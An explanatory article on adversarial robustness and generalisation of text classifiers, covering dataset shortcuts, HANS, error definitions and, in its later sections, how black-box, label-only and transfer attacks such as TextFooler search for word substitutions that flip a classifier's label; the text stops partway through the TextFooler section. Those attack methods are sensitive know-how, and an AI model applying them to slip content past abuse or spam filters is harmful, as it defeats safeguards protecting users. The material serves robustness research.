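# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: robustness to perturbation and generalisation to new data

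## What does a held-out test measure, and what can it miss?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are systems that sort reviews into positive and negative. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input, such as a typo or a synonym, that makes the classifier change its label although a human reader would not. Classifiers that score above 90% on standard tests can fail badly under such attacks. They can also lose accuracy without an attacker, just because the text comes from a new source. Researchers call the first problem poor robustness to perturbation and the second poor generalisation, and they have done much work on whether fixing one helps with the other. Both problems are easy to overlook because of how the field usually measures accuracy.

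### The tasks and the models

Three classification tasks are common in this research. In sentiment classification, the task is to decide whether a text, often a film review, is favourable. In abuse detection, it is to decide whether a comment is toxic. In natural language inference (NLI), it is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open a hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick.

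The classifier itself may be a small fine-tuned model or a large prompted one. The usual small models are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa. They first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text, and a developer then "fine-tunes" them by training them further on labelled examples of one task. With a large language model, the developer can instead describe the labels in a prompt and ask the model to choose one. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared the two approaches, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both since superseded) as the prompted models. On film reviews, the best prompted model had 96.5% accuracy against 94.8% for RoBERTa. On sorting news into four topics, RoBERTa was more accurate, at 94.6% against 91.4%. Small models remain in use partly because they are cheap. Classifying a million film reviews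 cost between $12 and $33 with the small models and between $843 and $2,120 with the large ones.

Much of the early evidence about attacks comes from a related task, extractive question answering, in which a system must pick out the part of a paragraph that answers a given question. The possible answers differ from one paragraph to the next, so this is not classification, but the models and the method of testing are similar. The standard dataset, SQuAD, has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Answers are usually scored with F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares some words with the right one.

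### What the score estimates

To measure a classifier, developers set aside some of the labelled examples before training and count how many of these the finished classifier labels correctly. This is the held-out test. The quantity they are after is the expected error, the probability that the classifier $f$ gets a fresh example wrong:

$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $y$ its correct label, and $P$ the probability distribution from which such pairs come. Nobody knows $P$, so developers estimate the error from $n$ held-out examples:

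$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one for a mistake and zero otherwise. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered held-out examples the classifier gets right, is $1-\hat{R}(f)$.

The standard assumption is that all training and test examples come independently from the same $P$. If the test examples do, the count is an unbiased estimate, provided nobody has used them to train the classifier or to choose between versions of it. We can expect a good score because the training examples also come from $P$.

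Accuracy measured on a finite test has some sampling error. If the true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy on $n$ items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 1,000 test items and 90% accuracy, this is 0.95 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 88.1% to 91.9%. A one-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one classifier is better than another. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples, and smaller tests have wider intervals. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which covers natural language inference in Hebrew, gives an interval of ±3.6 points for accuracies on 708 items.

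This calculation treats the trained classifier as fixed, but training also involves chance. The order of the examples and some of the starting weights are random, so a second run yields a slightly different model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The error on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the expected error was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent difference between good and bad runs came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger version of BERT, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 points for the expected error, so some runs did produce worse models.

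A held-out test score is statistically sound, but it measures only average performance, which can hide a group of examples on which the classifier does badly. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT to detect toxic comments and measured 92.6% accuracy overall. When they split the test comments into sixteen groups, by whether the comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned, accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%.

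The other limit is $P$ itself. In practice, $P$ is whatever procedure produced the dataset, with its particular websites, annotators and instructions. The held-out test and the training data come from the same procedure, so any quirk of that procedure appears in both, and learning the quirk raises a classifier's test score.

### Shortcuts

Researchers found a case of this in NLI in 2018. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read image captions as premises and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. A successor, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. The label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label. That guess is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI.

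Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypothesis alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They ran the same check on eight more datasets. On six of the ten datasets, their hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

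The clues came from the habits of people writing quickly. To contradict a premise, workers often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which is incompatible with most activities shown in photographs. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a detail the premise had not mentioned, with words such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For an entailed one, they made the premise vaguer, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. The worked example in the SNLI instructions, about the two dogs, contains both ideas, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it prompted workers to use them. Length was also a clue, because neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

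Each of these clues is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task generally. More test data from the same workers would have given a more precise estimate of the inflated score, but would not have exposed any of the shortcuts.

Even if a dataset contains shortcuts, a model that sees both sentences may not rely on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and a "hard" part, which it labelled incorrectly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the model relies on shortcuts, but examples that defeat a simple classifier may also be harder for other reasons or have wrong labels.

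A more direct test is to remove the clue and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava did this in 2026 with ten surface patterns that correlate with a label in MultiNLI. A language model rewrote each example to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label then fell, they counted the pattern as one the classifier used. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it is strongly associated with contradiction. The method correctly found no shortcuts in use in sentiment data, where words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label because they are what the task is about. The rewriting cannot hold everything else in a sentence fixed, so the measured effects are better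 read as upper bounds. Still, eight years after the hypothesis-only results, ordinary fine-tuning of a small model on MultiNLI produces a model that relies on shortcuts.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help by itself. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the original SNLI instructions. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the results, compared with 72% on the human-written corpus. GPT-4 repeated one contradiction especially often, and "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in its hypotheses. Careful construction works better, as in the Hebrew dataset from *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, which gets its contradictions from small edits to entailed statements and its neutral hypotheses from other documents. Hypothesis-only classifiers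 reach only 41% to 42% on that dataset, where chance is 33%.

### HANS and the hundred BERTs

Other shortcuts use both the premise and the hypothesis. A classifier might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training set that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second crude rule, so training on such data does little to make it learn grammar.

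HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether a model relies on the word-overlap rule or on either of two narrower versions of it. It consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from thirty templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. In a typical pair from the wrong half, the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The rule predicts entailment because the two sentences contain the same words, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

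BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. It scored between 95% and 99% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the right answer. On the pairs where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, where chance is 50%. Three older kinds of model did about as badly or worse. People found HANS harder than ordinary NLI, with crowd workers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, so their mistakes did not look like the product of an overlap rule.

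BERT's errors on HANS seem to come largely from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its original size, BERT's score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Because a model can memorise thirty templates, they also tested it on a separate set of word-overlap pairs built around comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"). Accuracy on the short pairs with no entailment rose from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones it rose only from 26% to 33%.

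A follow-up study shows how little the held-out score had constrained what BERT learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the label. They tested each model on MultiNLI's development set, which was not used in training and so served as a held-out test. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. With 9,815 examples, the 95% interval around a single score extends about 0.7 points either side, making it wider than the full range of the 100 scores. Any two models also agreed on 93% of the individual labels.

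On HANS, the same models' scores varied widely. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and lawyer example, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs and averaged 19%. Across all word-overlap pairs without entailment, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Held-out accuracy was therefore little help in choosing a model that handles grammar well, and a HANS result from a single fine-tuning run of BERT would have depended partly on luck. The runs may even differ in kind, not just in degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs that coped with word order and the runs that ignored it in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them.

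These results are old, but small models still do poorly on HANS. In Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 experiments, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI scored about 52% on HANS overall, where always answering "entailment" would score 50%. RoBERTa scored 74.5%, so better pretraining evidently helps. Prompting instead of fine-tuning does not fix the problem at this scale. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, scored 52.3%. None of these figures is for a large current model.

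### Adversarial examples

HANS consists of new sentences written to test a guess about what models get wrong. Another approach is to take a test example that the model gets right and look for a change that makes it fail. If the correct answer is still clear to people, the result is an adversarial example. The idea came from computer vision, where researchers had found that noise too faint for a person to notice could change the label a model gave an image. Text has no equivalent of faint noise, because changing a single word can change the meaning of a sentence, and this causes much of the difficulty in studying adversarial examples for text.

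In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, an early and influential test, Jia and Liang (2017) added one distracting sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph and left the questions and answers unchanged. To write the sentence, a program first altered the question, turning "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picked a fake answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park", and combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. The program tried the remaining sentences, at most five per question, on the model and kept the one that harmed its performance most.

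Adding a sentence to the text lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four systems studied most closely failed, they nearly always took their answer from the added sentence. Jia and Liang saw this as the opposite of the weakness in image models, which react to meaningless changes, because these systems failed to react when a changed word made a sentence irrelevant to the question.

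Human readers' scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Most of that drop comes from keeping the worst of several attempts, since even careful readers make occasional mistakes, so it is weak evidence that the examples are unclear to people. With a single distractor picked at random, people scored 89.2, while the four systems scored between 39 and 47. A second attack searched for any ten words that would confuse the model, grammatical or not, and lowered the four systems' average score from 75.7 to 6.7.

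Jia and Liang also retrained one system with distracting sentences in its training data, which raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used a different list of fake answers. On this version, the retrained system scored 39.2 and the original system scored 34.3. Apparently, the retrained system had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and the fake answers it had seen in training.

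## How does robustness to perturbation differ from generalisation to new data?

Robustness to perturbation concerns inputs chosen to harm a particular system, such as the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang's program picked to harm the question-answering system under test. Generalisation concerns inputs written without any system in mind, such as newspaper articles, though these can also be unlike the system's training data. A system has a separate expected error on each kind of input.

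### Three expected errors

The held-out test estimates the ordinary expected error $R(f)$, which is an average over texts from the training distribution $P$. Rare failures therefore barely affect it. If a classifier mislabels every review that contains a certain word, and one review in a thousand contains it, the failure adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error.

The expected worst-case error also depends on which changes an attacker may make. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, specify these with word lists. For each position that the attacker may change, a list gives the words that could stand there without altering the meaning, including the original word. The allowed set $S(x)$ contains every text that results from picking one word per list, so its size is the product of the lengths of the lists. Ten positions with five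 words each give 9,765,625 texts. The worst-case error is then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in S(x)\right]$$

This quantity averages over the original texts but takes the worst case over each text's variants. If the classifier mislabels even one of the ten million variants, the text counts as an error. Because $S(x)$ includes the original text, the worst-case error cannot be lower than the ordinary error.

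Accuracy under attack is the usual estimate of $1-R_{\text{adv}}(f)$. It tends to be too high, because an attack tries only a fraction of the variants and can miss one that works. An exhaustive check is possible if the attacker may change only a few words. Yang, Huang and colleagues note that a text of $n$ words, each with a list of at most $v$ words, has at most $\binom{n}{r}v^r$ variants with up to $r$ substitutions. For a text of 100 words, with five words in each list and up to two substitutions, the limit is 123,750 variants, few enough for a computer to check them all and prove that none fools the classifier.

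The third quantity is the expected error on a different distribution $Q$, such as reviews from another website or comments from a later year:

$$R_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, compare the corresponding accuracy, called out-of-domain accuracy, with accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation. Out-of-domain accuracy is an average over the texts in $Q$, without taking a worst case. The texts in $Q$ need not be variants of texts in $P$, and $R_Q(f)$ need not be higher than $R(f)$, since the new texts may be easier.

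### Splitting the worst-case error

A high worst-case error can mean that a classifier is inaccurate to begin with or that its correct answers are fragile. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two. They work with a classifier that has two labels and an attacker who can move an input a limited distance, but the same split holds for sets of text variants:

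$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = R(f) + B(f)$$

$$B(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in S(x)\right]$$

The split works because each text that counts towards the worst-case error does so in exactly one of two ways. Either the classifier gets the original wrong, which adds to $R(f)$, or it gets the original right and some variant wrong, which adds to $B(f)$. Zhang and colleagues call $B(f)$ the boundary error because these texts lie close to the boundary where the classifier switches from one label to the other.

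The attack success rate is the boundary error as a share of the correct answers, $B(f)/(1-R(f))$, at least for an attack that finds every error there is. It follows that

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

### Two models in opposite orders

The first two rows of the table describe invented sentiment classifiers. Model A has 95% clean accuracy and scores 90% on reviews from a new domain, but an attack can flip 60% of its correct answers. Model B has 88% clean accuracy and scores 70% on the new domain, but the attack flips only 10% of its correct answers. The third row describes a classifier that answers "positive" for every text, on a task where half of the reviews are positive.

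| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 38% | 90% |
| Model B | 88% | 10% | 79.2% | 70% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Model A's accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. Its worst-case error of 62% consists of 5 points of ordinary error and 57 points of boundary error. Model B's accuracy under attack is 0.88 × 0.90, or 79.2%, and its worst-case error of 20.8% consists of 12 points of ordinary error and 8.8 points of boundary error. A is far more accurate on the new domain, so a shop that wants to sort reviews from a site it has just bought should prefer A, as long as nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. B is far more accurate under attack, so a forum whose users reword their posts until they get past a filter should prefer B, as long as the posts keep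 coming from the same forum.

No attack can change the constant classifier's answer, so its boundary error is zero. It is even more accurate than model A under attack, although it is useless. How much such a classifier distorts a comparison depends on the measure. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) measures robustness as the drop in performance from the original test set to the attacked one. By that measure, the constant classifier is the most robust of the three, because it loses no points while B loses 8.8 and A loses 57. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, treats robustness as consistency between training and test results, so it counts a model that does badly on both as robust. Accuracy under attack is harder to misread because it includes ordinary errors, but it too needs to be read alongside clean accuracy.

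The denominator of an attack success rate also needs checking. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the size of the whole test set, instead of by the number of examples the classifier got right before the attack. If the attacker skips the examples the classifier already gets wrong, model A's rate is then 57% instead of 60%, and the gap between the two figures grows as clean accuracy falls.

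### Typos, dialect and paraphrase

The same piece of language, such as a real user's misspelling, can fall under any of the three definitions. If a developer collects both training and test data from one review site, its users' misspellings are part of $P$, and clean accuracy already reflects the classification errors they cause. If the developer trained the model on carefully edited newspaper reviews instead, the same misspellings are a distribution shift. They become a worst-case test only when somebody searches for a misspelling that fools the model.

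An attack that searches for harmful word substitutions fools a classifier far more often than random substitutions do. Yang, Huang and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews and succeeded on more than 89.7% of them by replacing 4.5 words on average. For each review, they also drew allowed variants at random to estimate the share of all such variants that BERT labels correctly. More than $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ draws are enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability $1-\delta$, which comes to 738 draws for a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence. For more than 90% of the reviews, BERT kept the correct label on over nine in ten random variants. Most reviews therefore had at least one variant that fooled BERT, but such variants were rare.

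Under the definitions, the random test measures expected error on a different distribution $Q$, which consists of randomly altered texts from $P$. Yang, Huang and colleagues think the result explains why models that are easy to attack still work on noisy text in practice. They tested random synonyms, though, so the result is only indirect evidence about typos. People also misspell the same words in the same ways rather than at random, and a model could be weak on exactly those misspellings.

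Dialect is usually a matter of generalisation. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) lists it with grammar errors and new domains among the natural shifts, which arise without anyone altering a text. Texts in a dialect can differ from the training data in several respects, including vocabulary, grammar and topic, and they have no original version to compare them with. If the training data contains a few such texts, a good average can hide poor accuracy on them, as it did for the worst group of toxic comments in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment. But dialect would become a perturbation if a researcher translated each test sentence into it and checked whether the classifier's label changed. If the researcher wrote several versions of each sentence and kept the one that fooled the model, the result would be a worst-case error.

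Paraphrase is harder to categorise. Jia and Liang describe it as the direct counterpart in language of faint noise in an image, but it is difficult to decide which texts belong in $S(x)$. Word lists give a set that a program can search, but they leave out most paraphrases and include some texts that are not paraphrases. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example of "the whole race of human kind", in which a synonym list may turn "race" into "competition". If $S(x)$ instead contains everything with the same meaning as $x$, it includes the same opinion written as a tweet, as a formal letter and in dialect. A low worst-case error over that set would require the classifier to cope with new styles of writing as well, so robustness to perturbation would include a good deal of generalisation. The sets that attacks actually search are much narrower.

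### Edits that should change the label

Even a tiny edit can change the correct answer. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John", which entails "I thank four people". Without the first comma, Anna is the mother's name, so the speaker thanks three people and the correct label is contradiction. A classifier that still answered "entailment" would be wrong, even though its output was stable under the edit.

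There are therefore two ways to fail on a small edit. A classifier is excessively sensitive if its label changes when the correct label does not, and excessively stable if its label stays the same when the correct label changes. Write $O(x)$ for the label that people would give. For a text that the classifier labels correctly, the two failures are

$$\text{excessive sensitivity:}\quad f(x')\neq f(x),\quad O(x')=O(x)$$

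$$\text{excessive stability:}\quad f(x')=f(x),\quad O(x')\neq O(x)$$

Chen and colleagues call examples of the first kind "fickle" and examples of the second "obstinate". They found both in a BERT model that classifies pairs of questions as duplicates or non-duplicates. The model correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with another question about the same difference. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" changed the prediction to non-duplicate. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" left the prediction unchanged and raised the model's confidence from 92.2% to 97.6%.

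BERT's errors on the doctor and lawyer pairs in HANS also show excessive stability. When Jia and Liang add a distracting sentence, the correct answer stays the same but the system's answer changes, which is excessive sensitivity by the formulas. Jia and Liang instead call the weakness "overstability", because the systems treat a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it were about Tesla moving there in 1880. The labels differ because the formulas compare two whole inputs, while Jia and Liang's diagnosis is about two sentences that the system fails to tell apart.

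The standard worst-case error measures only excessive sensitivity, since it assumes that every variant in $S(x)$ has the same correct label as the original. Training a model to have a low worst-case error can therefore make it too stable. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI with random synonym substitutions in the training sentences. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 36% to 11% for BERT and from 31% to 10% for RoBERTa. But the success rate of an antonym attack, which replaces one word with its antonym and succeeds if the model keeps its original label, rose from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. Clean accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed for BERT and fell by about 1.5 points for RoBERTa, so a held-out test would have given little sign of the problem.

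An antonym does not always change the correct label, so some of those successes are not real errors. For example, if the weather is bad instead of great, "we should go out and have fun" still entails an outdoor activity. This affects the antonym success rates themselves more than their increase, because the attack was the same before and after. The trade-off is also avoidable. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to keep its internal representations of synonym variants close to the original and those of antonym variants far from it. Antonym attacks then succeeded 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, although training on synonyms alone protected much better against synonym attacks.

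The clearest demonstration of excessive stability comes from images of handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label for 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. They then altered images by hand within that limit, and human labellers judged that 88% of the alterations turned one digit into another. The classifier's label matched the human one for only 12% of the altered images. The guarantee held, but it covered changes large enough to produce a different digit.

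Zhang and colleagues illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and robustness with a toy example that has the same mismatch. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$, and the attacker may move a number by up to $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has an ordinary error of 0% and a worst-case error of 100%, because the attacker can always reach a neighbouring stripe. A constant classifier has 50% for both. The perfect classifier's worst-case "errors" are all correct answers to changed inputs, but the formula counts them as wrong because it compares them with the old labels.

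One remedy is to compare $f(x')$ with $O(x')$ instead of with the original label. This counts both kinds of failure, but someone has to label each variant correctly, so researchers usually make small changes and assume that the label stays the same. Choosing the size of the changes carefully does not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, anyone could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest known example. In practice, testers separately check the classifier on edits that do change the label, as in contrast sets, which are small groups of edited test examples.

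### Adversarial inputs as a distribution shift

Li and colleagues argue that the two fields are separate partly by historical accident. Research on attacks began with worst cases and with continuous data such as images, so people treated it as a separate subject. They propose treating attacks, new domains and tests designed so that shortcuts fail as three kinds of covariate shift, in which the distribution of the texts changes but the correct label for any given text stays the same. On this view, an attack draws its texts from a new distribution close to the original one.

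The formulas partly support them. Suppose an attack turns each text $x$ from $P$ into a variant that depends on the classifier $f$, and let $Q_f$ be the distribution of these variants. The error under attack equals the expected error on $Q_f$, so the second quantity is a special case of the third, except that the distribution depends on the classifier.

That dependence is the best reason to distinguish robustness from generalisation. In the invented example, models A and B scored 90% and 70% on the same new reviews. Their scores under attack, 38% and 79.2%, come from different sets of texts because the attack searched for each model's weaknesses. If the developer retrains A, the texts change again. A tester could save the variants that fooled A and try them on B, but A's accuracy on that collection is zero by construction. Li and colleagues call ordinary accuracy meaningless for adversarial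 examples, except when a tester uses examples made against one model to test another. Attack studies report success rates and the number of queries an attack needs, while studies of new domains report accuracy.

Researchers can also specify tests of robustness more exactly than tests of generalisation. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness, gives a precise mathematical formulation of attacks but describes generalisation to other distributions as a more abstract notion. A tester can write down $S(x)$ and search it, but there is no agreed list of the distributions that count as "new data", so each study picks a few and the result holds for those.

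Attacks may also violate the assumption behind covariate shift, since a search guided only by the model's error can produce text that people would label differently or that hardly anyone would write. Li and colleagues accept that robustness to such text can be a poor guide to performance in realistic conditions. They think this robustness matters most where attackers are motivated, where a mistake could be disastrous or where nobody can foresee the inputs. As an example of the last case, they cite a Facebook translation that turned "good morning" in Arabic into "attack it" and led police to arrest the user who posted it. No attacker was involved, but average accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

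Treating attacks as a distribution shift is thus mathematically sound, and it gives a good reason to test a model in both ways. But only experiments or, in special cases, a theorem can show whether a model that improves on one $Q$ will improve on another. There are fewer such experiments than one might expect. Gokhale and colleagues observe that papers on new domains tend to report held-out and out-of-domain accuracy, while papers on attacks tend to report held-out accuracy and accuracy under attack, so neither group of researchers learns how its methods affect the other's measure.

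### What "robustness" means in different papers

Inconsistent vocabulary makes this harder to see. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) attributes the variety of definitions mainly to different ideas of what "robustness" should capture, and much less to disagreement about theory or evidence. Wang and colleagues use the broadest definition, under which robustness is performance on any test distribution other than the training one, whether it arose naturally or from deliberate changes to texts. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), another survey, divides the subject into adversarial robustness and natural robustness, and the second is largely what others call generalisation under distribution shift. In their survey of text classification, Yang, Song and colleagues use "OOD robustness" (OOD stands for "out of distribution") to mean reliable predictions under unintentional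 shifts. "Generalisation" is ambiguous too, since some researchers use "adversarially robust generalisation" for good performance on adversarial examples that a model has not seen before. When a paper reports improved robustness, the improvement may therefore be in either of the last two columns of the table of models A and B.

Standards bodies and regulators define these terms differently again. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US standards agency framework that is now under revision, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a single property, the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. It covers adversarial examples under security. A draft standard from the international bodies ISO/IEC uses "stability" for the ability to produce an unchanged output under specified perturbations, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is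 completely stable.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have both robustness and cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and lists adversarial examples among the cyber-attacks that providers should prevent. In a legal analysis, Finck (2025) and co-authors interpret both requirements as demands for resilience against disrupted performance, with robustness covering unintentional causes and cybersecurity covering deliberate ones. On that reading, a misspelling that misleads a high-risk classifier is a cybersecurity problem if deliberate and a robustness problem if accidental, even when the texts are identical.

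## How do attacks on text classifiers work?

A text counts towards the worst-case error if an attacker can find even one allowed variant that fools the classifier. Attackers can often calculate such a variant for an image, but they have to search for one when attacking text.

### Why text needs a search

An attacker who has an image classifier's parameters can find the faint noise that fools it by computing the gradient of the error, which shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise the error.

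A neural network for text turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers too. But slightly changing the embedding of "superb" gives numbers that don't correspond to any word, so nobody can type the result. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that substituting the nearest real word may produce nonsense, because words with similar embeddings need not have similar meanings. Text also lacks the standard measures of distance that images have, so Gao and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other.

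Text attacks choose between separate alternatives. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) notes that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Practical attacks typically try between a few dozen and a few thousand combinations.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the model's output. Some classifiers return a score for each label, such as 90% positive and 10% negative, so the attacker can tell that a change has helped even if the label stays the same. Others return only the label, so most changes seem to have no effect. According to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), most real services give no scores.

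Label-only attacks start by heavily altering the text, replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then put back as many of the original words as they can while the label stays wrong, and use their remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. LBA, an attack proposed by Guo and colleagues, keeps count of the positions where changes have produced wrong labels and favours further changes there.

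An attacker who cannot query the target can attack a different model and hope that the altered texts also fool the target. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tried this with texts that had fooled older neural networks. BERT still labelled 88% to 90% of the film reviews correctly, but only 59% to 68% of the NLI pairs. Newer methods combine this approach with a few queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports that one such method had a 97.9% success rate on long film reviews against a BERT model defended by SHIELD.

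### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library that rebuilds sixteen published attacks from interchangeable parts. Each attack has a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

The goal defines what counts as success, which for a classifier is usually any wrong label, though a targeted attack needs a particular one. The transformation generates possible changes, for example by listing synonyms for a word. The constraints rule out changes that seem to alter the text too much, such as replacing a word with a different part of speech. The search method determines which changes the attack tries and in what order. In the worst-case error, the transformation and constraints determine the allowed set $S(x)$, and the search method determines how much of that set the attack explores.

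An attack can have a high success rate because it searches well or because it accepts poor-quality altered texts. Morris and colleagues found an example of the second when they reran a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones. The published attack succeeded on 97.0% of long film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words. The version in TextAttack, which checks more strictly that each new word fits its context, succeeded 73.0% of the time and changed 4.0% of the words.

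### TextFooler on one film review

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack uses a classifier's scores but not its gradients. In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The story is slow but the cast is superb" a score of 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative.

TextFooler begins by deleting each word in turn and submitting what remains. If $F_Y(X)$ is the score of the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, the importance of the word $w$ is the drop in that score:

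$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

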